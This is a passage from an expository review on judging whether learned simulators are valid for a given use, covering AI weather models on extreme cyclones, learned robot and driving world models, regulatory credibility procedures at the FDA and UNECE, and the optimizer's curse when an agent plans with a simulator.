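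The forecaster's dilemma can't explain this, because the team trained all the networks in the same way and tested them on the same storms. The control version also rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause. The usual scores didn't reveal the problem, because the networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, weak cyclones and even the tracks of strong ones.

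The networks trained without the strong storms of only one ocean did much better there. The version trained without strong western Pacific storms matched the full version on three of 13 cyclones in that region. Storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way, although many of them have equally low pressure. They draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. The training data seem to need storms that work in the same way and are strong enough.

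Sun and colleagues also checked a physical law. Above the layer of air slowed by the surface, the winds around a tropical cyclone nearly satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed around it, g gravity and f a number that reflects the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure, and the right side is what it takes to keep the air circling. ERA5 storms obey this. FourCastNet's did not within about 200 km of the centre, and the version trained on everything was no better than the version without strong storms. So a network can forecast a storm's pressure fairly well while getting the relation between pressure and wind wrong. That may be good enough for a warning about the storm's category, but not for a surge forecaster who wants to take the winds near the core from the same run.

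The experiment was limited to one older model and one type of extreme. Newer models may do better, although Sun and colleagues expect the same failure in any model that developers train only to predict the next state from the current one. The experiment also tested networks that nobody uses for forecasting. It suggests that the full version would have trouble with a cyclone stronger than any since 1979, but only by analogy, since no such storm was available to test it on.

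### Pushing the model and watching the response

*Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) tests whether Pangu-Weather responds to a disturbance as the atmosphere would. Hakim and Masanam started from calm, averaged conditions unlike any real day and made a local change, such as adding a steady source of heat in the tropics or a small area of low pressure. In the atmosphere, the effects of such a change take time to travel. The effects spread outwards realistically in all four experiments, although nothing in the model's training enforces this delay and Hakim and Masanam had expected the disturbance to alter the weather all over the globe at once. Low pressure over the subtropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane if it started deep enough, but not if they removed the moisture from the air.

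This is good evidence against the idea that the model only matches today's map to a similar one in its training data, because the training data held nothing similar. The result doesn't extend to every disturbance. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather strongly damps small random changes in its first step, and that they need about four days to grow back to their original size. Selz and Craig had earlier found that the model lacks the butterfly effect. In the real atmosphere, tiny differences grow fastest, but the model's errors grow at a rate that doesn't depend on how small they were at the start. Pangu-Weather may therefore be adequate for exploring how a hurricane forms but inadequate for estimating how far ahead anyone could forecast it.

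Researchers have begun to use similar methods to invent storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model that lets a computer trace how each detail of the starting conditions affects the result. They searched for small changes to the start of Hurricane Fiona (2022) that would turn it towards the American coast, and found a storm with a track like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. Planners and insurers could use such storms, which are possible but have never happened. But this kind of search will find a model's mistakes as readily as real dangers, and the tests on withheld cyclones suggest that learned models are least reliable for storms like these. Insurers should want a physics-based model to reproduce such a storm before they rely on it.

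### Warmer climates

Climate change will expose learned models to conditions outside their training data. In a 2024 study that Sun and colleagues cite as encouraging, Thomas Rackow and colleagues started three learned weather models from the simulated weather of a world 2.9 °C warmer. The forecasts were still skilful, but two of the models drifted back towards the cooler climate they were trained on.

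A drift like this does little harm in a short forecast, because the starting conditions supply the extra warmth, but much more in a climate projection, where the model has to maintain that warmth itself. Suppose a model each day loses 1% of any warmth beyond its training climate. If it starts 3 °C warmer than that climate, it will be only 0.15 °C too cold after five days, but after a year of running on its own output it will have lost 97% of the warming.

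NeuralGCM, a hybrid model from Google, solves equations for the large-scale motion of the air and uses a neural network for the processes that other climate models parameterise. It can simulate several decades of recent climate, but its developers reported in 2024 that it does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. The equations for air motion still hold in a warmer world, but the neural network was trained only on clouds and rain in the present climate.

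Sun and colleagues also warn about climate emulators, learned models that people hope to run for thousands of simulated years to estimate how often rare disasters occur. If a network can't extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones, a longer run won't produce the missing strong storms. The estimate would still be limited by the few decades of weather in the training data.

### Whether good scores can support a new use

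Philosophers of science have started to examine what a score on a standard test, or benchmark, entitles anyone to conclude. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the inference as

M(F) ∧ A → I

Models' scores on a large random sample of held-out cases show only how well the models will do on average in further cases of the same kind. Any broader conclusion also needs assumptions that the scores don't establish.

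Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a procedure from psychological testing: state the conclusion, state the conditions it needs, gather evidence for and against them, and narrow the conclusion to fit. Suppose a coastal town wants to use FourCastNet for Category 5 storm warnings because its global scores are excellent. This requires the model's skill in ordinary weather to carry over to the strongest cyclones. The withheld-storm experiment shows that it carries over only if the training data contain comparable storms from some region. The town might then use the model to forecast storm tracks, and strength within the range of the training data, but keep a physics-based forecast for greater strengths.

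*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) explains why scores leave this gap. Training favours small errors, and many different rules can give equally small ones. Two learned thermometers could both pass the usual checks and still disagree increasingly as the temperature rises. The paper is about measuring instruments, but FourCastNet shows the same problem in forecasting. The networks trained with and without strong storms performed almost identically on global weather but very differently on Hurricane Lee.

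A learned model can deserve trust in a new use before anyone knows how it works, because an experiment that tests the assumption behind that use can provide some of the support that a known mechanism would. Modellers trusted artificial viscosity long before they could fully explain it. The result for the two oceans supports using FourCastNet on strong storms in a region where its training data contained none, with some loss of skill, though nobody can say which rule the network has learned.

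A controlled test still depends on knowledge of physics, because someone has to decide which cases to withhold from training. Sun and colleagues knew that tropical and extratropical storms work differently. A tester who sorted storms by pressure alone would have found many below 988 hectopascals still in the reduced training set, and would have concluded that a Category 5 cyclone was not new to the model.

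## Paired tests of learned environments for robots and vehicles

A weather service can judge a learned model by waiting for the weather, because its forecasts don't change where a cyclone goes. Robots and cars do change what happens next, so their developers need a world model, which predicts how an environment changes in response to an agent's actions. The rule that the network has to learn gains an extra input:

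x(t + Δt) = M(x(t), a(t), θ)

Here x(t) is usually a set of recent camera pictures, a(t) is the robot's action, and θ again stands for the network's adjustable numbers.

The extra input makes good training data much scarcer. Recordings of a robot contain only the actions that somebody made it take, and Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* that most of them show successes. They therefore give a network few examples of mistimed grips or dropped cups, which are what a tester most wants to know about. Tu and colleagues altered the movements in successful recordings to produce faulty ones. They had no video of what the faulty movements would have caused, so they trained the network with automatic scores for whether its video matched the movements and looked physically plausible. This should make the generated failures more believable, but they may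 still differ from what would really have happened.

A network can also learn what usually accompanies an action without learning what the action causes. In one example from *WorldGym* (2025), a simulated stove turned red before the robot's gripper switched it on, and stayed on after the gripper switched it off. In successful demonstrations, a gripper that reaches for the knob nearly always turns it, so a network could predict those recordings well without learning that turning the knob heats the stove.

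### The same controllers in video and in reality

A controller, which robotics researchers call a policy, is the program that chooses a robot's actions. In a paired test, researchers run the same controller from the same starting scene on a real robot and in the learned simulator. The simulator generates the next pictures from the controller's action, and the controller responds to those pictures with another action, so small errors can build up as the cycle repeats. Learned simulators are attractive because testing on real robots takes a lot of human work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an evaluation of one controller, OpenVLA, that took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 real trials.

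Google DeepMind ran one of the larger paired tests, reported in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, and trained it further on robot recordings. They then used it to compare eight versions of a controller for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a particular compartment of a box. The comparison covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people marked each eight-second video as a success or a failure. The whole study used more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the controllers accurately, and its success rates were lower than the real ones but had a strong linear correlation with them.

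The team also changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the best controller, the simulator correctly predicted that toys would reduce success the least and unfamiliar objects the most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, but it was calculated from only a handful of points. The simulator was less useful for comparing controllers on unfamiliar objects, because all the controllers did badly.

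Academic groups have found similar agreement on a smaller scale. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, tested four types of controller, at several stages of training, on four tasks with 20 starting positions each. The correlations were strong, but on three of the tasks the controllers scored slightly higher in the simulator than in reality, the opposite of Veo's error. A success rate near 50% measured over 20 trials has a standard error of about 11 points, so small differences are hard to detect. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) likewise found that two learned simulators made tasks too easy, though with only five real trials per task and controller. Users therefore have to measure the error of each learned simulator rather than apply one standard correction.

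*Physical Canvas* (2026) compared three controllers on four tasks, using three batches of 20 scenes for each combination. Adding information about the state of the scene to the training raised the average correlation with real success from 0.602 to 0.885.

All these tests used scenes fairly close to the training data, apart from Veo's altered ones. *PolaRiS* (2025) tried Ctrl-World, an openly available video model, in unfamiliar environments and got much worse results. The model often invented things when the robot touched an object, and it ranked the controllers wrongly. The study's measure of this was the mean maximum rank violation:

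MMRV = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |R_i − R_j| × W_ij

where n is the number of controllers, R_i is the real success rate of controller i, and W_ij is 1 if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking scores 0. Ctrl-World scored 0.22, while Veo scored 0.06 when ranking the four kinds of scene change. The makers of PolaRiS were promoting a rival simulator, so they had an interest in this result, but others have also found reversals. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some video models ranked a controller called Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA does better on real robots.

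### Choosing a controller and certifying one

Correlation and rank violation do not measure whether simulated success rates match real ones. If three controllers succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in reality, and a simulator gives them 60%, 50% and 40%, its correlation is 1 and its rank violation is 0. Yet it reports a 40% failure rate for a controller that fails 10% of the time.

*GSWorld* (2025) found a milder version of this on a real robot, with a simulator that uses three-dimensional reconstructions of scenes instead of a learned video model. Averaged over four tasks, two controllers succeeded 50% and 55% of the time in reality and 41% and 43.5% in simulation, so the simulator ranked them correctly but underestimated both success rates.

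Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, explain when this happens. If a simulator misstates the score of controller A by b_A and that of controller B by b_B, then

error in the comparison = b_A − b_B

and any error that the two share cancels, as the surge model's extra 0.4 m did for the flood barriers. They trained 45 controllers for each of two animated bodies, a running cheetah and a walker, and used a standard physics simulator in place of reality. Their learned model put about 98% of the pairs in the right order for the cheetah and 90% for the walker.

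Choosing the best of many controllers is harder than ranking a typical pair, because a larger group is more likely to contain one whose performance the model badly overestimates. For the walker, the average loss from using the controller the model ranked highest, adjusted for the range of scores, rose from about 0.05 to 0.08 as the number of candidates grew from 8 to 32. For the cheetah, the loss stayed tiny.

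The error can also grow with the controller's skill, and then it doesn't cancel. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested learned simulators on eight controllers from 300 starting positions, with LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator, as the reference. One learned simulator, a version of the video model Wan2.2, had a correlation of 0.91 with LIBERO across the eight controllers. Its results for the three best controllers were as follows.

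| Success in LIBERO | Success in the Wan2.2 simulator |
|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | 66.7% |

The best of the three controllers ranks last in the simulator. Someone choosing by simulator results would still pick a controller that succeeds 82% of the time, only three percentage points below the best, and the rank violation for the three is 0.05. Someone using the simulator for certification would conclude that the best controller fails a third of the time, more than twice its rate in LIBERO. The simulator is therefore adequate for picking a good controller if a loss of three points is acceptable, but not for estimating how often that controller fails.

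PrimeSim's own model did much better, ordering all eight controllers correctly with an average error of 2.8 points and none above 7. But an error of 7 points would still turn a failure rate of 15% into 8% or 22%. Agreement with LIBERO is also weak evidence of real-world performance. PolaRiS found that nearly all the controllers it tested scored between 90 and 95% in LIBERO, though some did well on real robots and others did poorly.

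Errors that flatter a controller are the more dangerous kind for certification. *DreamTrue* (2026) examined a learned simulator that often showed the robot completing its task after a failed grasp. Compared with RoboTwin, another conventional simulator, its results followed

predicted success = 0.919 × reference success + 0.087

so a controller that succeeded 10% of the time appeared to succeed about 18% of the time. The error nearly vanished for controllers that almost always succeeded. DreamTrue's developers trained their own model to follow the robot's actions more faithfully, and the average error fell from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

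Alvarado's objection to success rates also applies here, because even an accurate success rate doesn't show whether a robot that failed left a glass on the table or crushed it. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared seven world models with RoboTwin and found that their rates for particular kinds of failure were off by 16 to 34 points on average. One model's results correlated positively with RoboTwin's for planning failures and slightly negatively for execution failures.

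Certifying a controller also takes far more trials than choosing one. If a controller succeeded in all 80 of DeepMind's combinations of scene and instruction, and these were a random sample of its intended use, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its reliability was at least about 96%. Simulation makes it practical to run millions of trials, but they would measure reliability in the simulator, and running more of them would not reduce the simulator's error. Ariq and Ahmad used trials in the reference simulator to try to correct their model's comparisons. With 64 such trials, their deliberately cautious method could guarantee its choice in 13% of cases for the cheetah and in none for the walker.

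A simulator that can't be used to certify a controller may still be good for finding its faults. DeepMind's team generated scenes containing hazards and looked for dangerous behaviour. In one, someone told the robot to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. False alarms are acceptable in this use because engineers can check each suspected fault in reality. But a search that finds nothing gives little reassurance, since the simulator may be unable to show the faults that matter.

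### Cars and recorded drives

Paired tests are harder to run for driving simulators, because researchers can put a robot arm and a cup back where they started but can't restage a busy junction with the same drivers. Developers can compare the simulator with recorded drives, but these show only how other people responded to what the car actually did. If new software would have braked a second earlier, the recording can't show whether the van behind would have stopped. Agreement with the recordings is therefore evidence that the simulator works for actions like the recorded ones, but developers need separate evidence, such as trials on a closed track, to show that it works for other actions.

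Choromanski and colleagues cite work by the self-driving company Wayve as a demonstration that world models and edited scenes can help evaluate road safety. Generating a convincing near-collision is an achievement, but a safety case also depends on how often the car would avoid the collision, and only comparison with real driving can support a simulator's estimate of that rate.

A public agency that buys a self-driving shuttle may be unable to make those measurements. In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a July 2026 policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Zhang, Wald and colleagues note that the most useful simulator is often the vendor's own, because it depends on private details of the vehicle's sensors and known faults. The agency may then be unable to tell a robust shuttle from one that does well only in conditions the vendor chose.

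### Validity as an object of oversight

The HAI brief argues that existing AI policy deals mainly with what a system generates and what it may do, and that world models also require oversight of whether the learned environment is valid for its intended use. Its main concern is that flaws in the environment can carry over to every system trained in it and every certificate that relies on it.

The brief's example is a car that developers both train and test in a model that understates the risk of skidding in rain. Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Ignoring the time taken to react, a car's stopping distance is

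d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, μ the grip of the tyres and g gravity. Suppose the real grip on a wet road is 0.4 but the model has 0.6. A car that learns to stop within 40 m will drive at up to 78 km/h, and it will pass every test in the same model. On a real road it would need 60 m, and would hit an obstacle 40 m away at about 45 km/h. More tests in the same model would only repeat the mistake.

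Zhang, Wald and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use. Older benchmarks mostly measure how good the video looks. Newer ones test some physical understanding, but a model can score well on them despite weak physical reasoning. The robot studies support this conclusion. Ma and colleagues compared automatic measures of video quality with people's judgements of whether simulated robot trials had the right outcome. Background steadiness correlated negatively with those judgements (−0.45), because a model can score well on steadiness by showing a still picture whatever the robot does. Some models also began convincingly but lost track of objects over 40 seconds.

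The brief recommends that governments fund better measurement and that independent evaluators choose the test conditions as well as run the tests. It also recommends keeping existing field-testing requirements until better methods exist. Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia and Google, and one of the brief's authors, Fei-Fei Li, runs World Labs, a company that develops world models. These interests might make the authors too hopeful about the technology's benefits, but they give little reason to exaggerate its benchmarks' weaknesses.

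Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* turns the brief's idea into duties for whoever deploys a system. Deployers must establish that the learned environment is valid for the intended use before they trust the system, because errors can spread unnoticed once others rely on it. They should also be able to say where the environment stops being reliable and who can halt deployment if the evidence is inadequate. This is close to Parker's adequacy for purpose, but it also specifies who must show that adequacy. The commentary doesn't say how much error is acceptable for a given use, so a deployer could answer all its questions and still accept too much.

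In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) of the University of York argues that good prediction would not be enough for safety assurance, even if developers achieved it. Safety assurance means building justified confidence that a system will stay acceptably safe in its intended setting, including when sensors degrade or assumptions fail. A model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but engineers need to know what would happen to a particular car if visibility got worse. The two can differ a lot. People tend to slow down in fog, so a model trained on their driving might underestimate the danger of fog to a car that doesn't.

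Zou's contrast between correlation and cause is too sharp for some of the models in these tests. DeepMind's team deliberately changed the scenes, and Veo predicted which changes would do the most harm. Learned models can evidently predict the effects of some interventions, at least those that someone has checked in reality.

Zou's point about assumptions is stronger. World models usually come without a statement of the conditions under which their predictions hold, so engineers have to establish those conditions separately, and the car has to detect when it has left them. A shuttle operator who knows that nobody has compared the simulator's rain with real rain can keep the shuttle off the road on wet days, even if it scored well in simulation.

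## How regulators tie credibility to a context of use

A regulator has to accept or refuse evidence that someone else produced and wants to rely on, whereas a shuttle operator can decide alone to stay off wet roads. *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007), a National Research Council report for American environmental agencies, describes the problem in terms close to Parker's, as whether a model behaves enough like the real system for the regulatory context. Medical device regulators have since written a procedure for answering that question.

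The procedure comes from V&V 40, an engineering standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published as *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018). The standard requires credibility in proportion to how far a decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision would do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on it in its guidance for manufacturers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). The guidance covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms, so it does not cover a purely machine-learned simulator of an implant.

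### From a question to a verdict

The manufacturer first states a question of interest. In a 2024 FDA webinar on the guidance, the agency's Pras Pathmanathan said this question should be about the real world, usually about the device, and that "is the device safe?" is too broad. A better question is whether a metal implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial loads.

The context of use comes next. V&V 40 uses this phrase differently from Parker, to mean the model's role and scope in answering the question, including whether bench tests, animal studies or clinical data will also help answer it.

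The manufacturer then rates the model risk, which is the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong decision and the decision leads to harm. This rating combines model influence, which is how much the simulation counts compared with the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how severe and how likely the harm from a wrong decision would be. The same program can therefore be low-risk in one submission and high-risk in another.

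Under V&V 40, a riskier use calls for higher credibility goals. The standard divides credibility into factors, such as the number of physical samples in a validation test, and gives each factor a scale for setting its goal. For samples, the scale runs from one, through several, to a statistically meaningful number.

The evidence is mostly the familiar verification and validation. V&V 40 adds a separate judgement of applicability, meaning how closely the validation tests resemble the intended use. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts how bone will change around a hip implant. Engineers may validate it by measuring strain in a synthetic bone on a bench, but its users care about living patients with different anatomies.

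V&V 40 implicitly assumes that validation means a well-controlled bench test planned for the purpose. The FDA's guidance accepts a wider range of evidence and sorts it into eight kinds, without ranking them. One kind suits simulated clinical trials, in which a model of the device runs inside many virtual patients. Nobody can check each virtual patient against a real person, but the manufacturer can compare the group with data on the real population.

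The last step is to judge adequacy, which the FDA wants manufacturers to do twice. Before gathering the evidence, they explain why the planned work would be enough, and they can ask the agency whether it agrees. Afterwards, they explain why the results are enough. Setting the standard in advance makes it harder to choose a lenient one after seeing the results. But the FDA doesn't say how much credibility any type of submission needs, and a manufacturer that misses a goal may still argue that the evidence is sufficient. The agency says this final decision takes clinical and engineering judgement.

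### One plate in two roles

In *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, Park and Lee (2026) apply the V&V 40 steps to one model for two different uses. The model simulates a titanium plate that surgeons screw across a broken rib. It divides the plate into small elements and calculates how they deform in a standard bending test, in which two rollers press down on the plate while it rests on two others.

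In the first use, a manufacturer lengthens the plate by adding screw holes and offers the simulation as the only evidence that this doesn't weaken it. In the second, the manufacturer adds plates already curved to fit the chest, and the simulation supports physical tests on them. A plate that fails could injure the patient or require another operation. Park and Lee rate this as a medium consequence in both cases, so the two uses differ only in the model's influence.

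| | Simulation replaces the test | Simulation supports the test |
|---|---|---|
| Model influence | High | Medium |
| Decision consequence | Medium | Medium |
| Error allowed | Under 5% | Under 10% |
| Uncertainty in the comparison | Must be included | Not required |

Park and Lee ran the more demanding set of checks once and used them for both purposes. They bent four flat eight-hole plates and compared five measurements with the model's results. The errors ranged from 2.2% to 4.7%, so the model met both limits. On the curved plates, the errors reached about 7%, which is acceptable for a model that supports a test but would be too much for one that replaces it.

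The flat-plate result is less secure than it looks. Park and Lee combined the uncertainty in the measurements, u_D, with the uncertainty from the model's inputs, u_input:

u_val = √(u_D² + u_input²)

For the plate's stiffness this is √(0.19² + 1.04²), or 1.06 newtons per millimetre. They multiplied it by 1.73 to get a margin of 1.83. The model's error was 1.26, or 2.2% of the measured stiffness. With the margin added, the error would be 3.09, or 5.4%. The same calculation gives 5.2% to 6.8% across all five measurements. A regulator who wanted to be confident that the error was below 5% would therefore reject the model, while one who only needed it to be below 10% would accept it.

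Park and Lee instead compared the error alone with the 5% limit, and checked separately whether it was smaller than the margin. Three of the five measurements passed the second check. Failing this check can show that an error is too large to be noise. But noisier experiments widen the margin and make the check easier to pass, so passing it doesn't show that the error is small.

Park and Lee set the friction between plate and rollers to 0.1 because that value best matched the flat-plate tests. At 0.05 or 0.2, at least one measurement would have missed the 5% limit, so the good match is partly the result of tuning. The curved plates are a better test because Park and Lee kept the friction setting they had already chosen. The errors were larger for those plates.

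The model predicted changes of less than 0.2% for the longer plates. This is easy to believe because the standard test keeps the rollers the same distance apart however long the plate is, so the extra holes lie outside the part that bends. Any error shared by the long and short plates also cancels in the comparison, as it did for the two flood barriers. But nobody bent a longer plate, and Park and Lee say someone would have to before the simulation could serve as stand-alone evidence, so by their account the model isn't yet ready for the first use.

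The case also shows two ways the procedure can fail to serve its purpose. First, Park and Lee set lower goals for the number of samples and loading conditions because they had few samples and only one loading condition. Goals are supposed to follow from the risk, and a manufacturer that bases them on the available evidence can always meet them. Second, the limits of 5% and 10% come from the risk level, without a calculation of how much error is acceptable for the particular decision. Suppose a plate had to withstand 100 newtons before bending permanently. An error of 5% wouldn't matter if the model predicted 114 newtons, but it could put a weak plate on the market if the model predicted 103. The FDA does advise manufacturers to compare predictions with safety thresholds, which would catch this problem.

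Other uses fall elsewhere on the scale. In ASME's worked example, *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026), a model of part of an artificial knee identifies which size is the worst case for a fatigue test. A physical test still follows, but if the model is wrong, the wrong size will be tested. A 2024 review, *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves*, applies the FDA's steps to a more ambitious use, in which heart valve simulations are meant to replace laboratory tests that an international standard recommends.

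### AI models in drug decisions

In January 2025 the FDA proposed a similar procedure for AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out seven steps and credits V&V 40 for the question of interest, the context of use and the assessment of model risk. It uses two hypothetical drugs as examples.

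Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants an AI model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The model alone would decide, and a mistake could leave someone without treatment during a dangerous reaction, so the FDA rates the model's influence, the consequence of a wrong decision and the overall risk as high.

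Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system uses images to check whether each one contains the right amount. A wrong amount could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But because the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

How much the second check lowers the risk depends on whether it would catch the model's mistakes. Suppose the AI system wrongly passes a batch in which 1% of the vials are underfilled, and the manufacturer measures 50 vials from the batch. The chance that the sample contains no underfilled vial is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, although the same sample would almost certainly catch a fault affecting half the batch. A rating of "low influence" is therefore justified only for the kinds of error that the other evidence can detect.

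When a model's credibility falls short, the draft allows the company to add other evidence, test the model more rigorously, add training data, introduce controls, or change the modelling approach. If none of that is enough, the company has to revise the context of use or give it up.

Some of the draft's provisions are less necessary for physics-based models. Test data must be independent of the development data, for example from a different trial or health system. If a person will work with the model, the company should test how well the two perform together. Companies should keep monitoring models that stay in use, as in manufacturing, in case new data differ from the training data.

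The document is still a draft, according to both the FDA's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Assessment in Drug Development* (2026), a software company's guide updated in October 2026. Even a final version would contain recommendations that companies could meet in other ways. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the departures of the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer have left the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain, though the acting commissioner calls AI a top priority.

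### Virtual tests for automated vehicles

Vehicle regulators now have binding rules on the credibility of simulations. On 24 June 2026 WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, adopted rules that Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The rules consist of two parallel texts, a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation No. 185, which sets the terms on which authorities approve vehicles.

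Both texts require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed technical regulation, the evidence must come from virtual tests, test tracks and real roads. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. This partly meets the HAI brief's demand for oversight of the simulated environment itself.

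The rules are open to argument, and much will depend on how approval authorities interpret "credible" in practice. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft technical regulation, notes that the draft relies on safety assurance instead of explicit performance figures. Officials have been preparing a companion document with explanations and examples, and GlobalAutoRegs lists frameworks for simulation credibility among the document's subjects. The drafters planned to bring a revised version of the document to a meeting in September 2026.

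A safety case also covers far more than a rib plate's question of interest, because it has to show that the system can perform the whole driving task within its operational design domain, the conditions for which the manufacturer designed it. A manufacturer can list those conditions, such as dry motorways in daylight, but not every situation that other drivers will create within them. Using simulation, track tests and road tests together should reduce the reliance on any one of them. But track and road tests can supply only a few cases of rare near-collisions, so most of the evidence about those may come from simulation, even if its influence on the safety case as a whole looks moderate.

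### What happens after approval

A regulator judges a model before it is used, so acceptance doesn't show that the model's answers later proved right. In preparing its draft, the FDA drew on more than 500 drug submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023. That figure measures how common such models have become, not their accuracy. Park and Lee's evidence comes only from the laboratory.

A study of outcomes would compare the predictions of simulations that regulators had accepted with what happened to the products. Counting failures could miss large errors in those predictions. Suppose a model predicts that a plate can bear 114 newtons, but its true strength is only 70 and breathing and coughing never load it beyond 60. Every plate would survive in patients, even though the prediction was more than 60% too high. Researchers would do better to measure the predicted quantity itself, for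 instance by bending plates from later production. They would also learn little about models that regulators had refused, because the products often wouldn't have reached patients in the same form.

The UN rules could eventually provide better evidence of this kind, because they require manufacturers to monitor vehicles after deployment and report on their safety. If a simulator predicted one hard braking event per 1,000 km and the fleet recorded three, regulators would know that something in the simulator or its scenarios was wrong. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, also treats the rules as a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology.

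The rib-plate study shows that people can assess a simulation for a specific purpose, including setting numerical limits and giving reasons for refusing a use. Park and Lee could do this because they could specify the material, the test and the family of shapes in advance. They warn that a very different cross-section would need further validation, so a manufacturer simulating one would have to write a new context of use and gather evidence for it before relying on the result.

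## What happens when an agent chooses the questions

Before testing their model, Park and Lee knew which family of plates it would have to handle. An AI agent that plans with a simulator proposes an action, simulates the result, and may repeat this millions of times before it acts. Each proposal is a question to the simulator, and nobody has listed these questions in advance.

Adequacy in a context of use is a statement about an average:

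reliability = Σ (share of uses that ask q) × (chance that the simulator is right about q)

where the sum runs over every question q in the context. Testers can estimate this if the shares are fixed and they draw their cases at random from actual use. An agent that is free to propose any action sets the shares itself, and it does so after seeing the simulator's answers.

Suppose an agent operates the floodgates of the invented coastal town. It tries out schedules in the surge model and uses the one that promises the lowest water. Three things can go wrong:

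- **Untested questions.** The agent may try something no operator has ever done, such as moving the gates every ten minutes. The model may be right about this, but nobody has evidence either way.
- **Selected errors.** The agent may choose a schedule because the model is wrong about it. If a fault in the program makes a little water vanish whenever a gate closes, schedules with many closures will look best.
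- **A changed target.** The agent's actions may alter the system. Fast flow through half-open gates could deepen the channel until the model's map of the sea bed is out of date.

Human users also ask untested questions and change the systems they simulate. Engineers might build more of the floodgates that a program mishandles, but not because it mishandles them. A search for the plan with the best simulated result, however, favors plans that the program's mistakes make look better.

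### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the simplest form of this problem. Suppose an analyst estimates the value of several plans and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error that averages zero, so no single estimate is biased. But the highest one is probably too high, so the chosen plan will on average turn out worse than estimated.

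If the plans are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average overrating depends only on the number of plans, n, and the standard deviation of the errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives it from the chance, Φ(v)ⁿ, that all n errors fall below v standard deviations. The largest error averages 0.85 standard deviations for three plans and 1.54 for ten. The same formula gives about 2.5 for 100 plans and 4.9 for a million.

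The overrating shrinks if some plans really are better than others. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their figures covers three plans whose true values are equally spaced. With a gap of one standard deviation, the overrating falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and the analyst picks the best plan 73% of the time. With a gap of three standard deviations, the overrating falls to 0.07.

Shared errors also reduce the overrating, because an error that raises every estimate equally can't help one plan beat another, as in the comparison of the two flood barriers. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the overrating is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

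*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the curse is an inflated estimate, not necessarily a bad decision. If all the plans are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the agent chooses. But the inflated estimate matters if the agent has to meet a safety limit. Suppose the agent may use a schedule only if the model predicts that the water will stay at least 0.2 m below the top of the sea wall, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 m. If the agent tries 100 schedules that would all bring the water exactly to the top, the model will typically predict 0.25 m to spare for the best-looking one.

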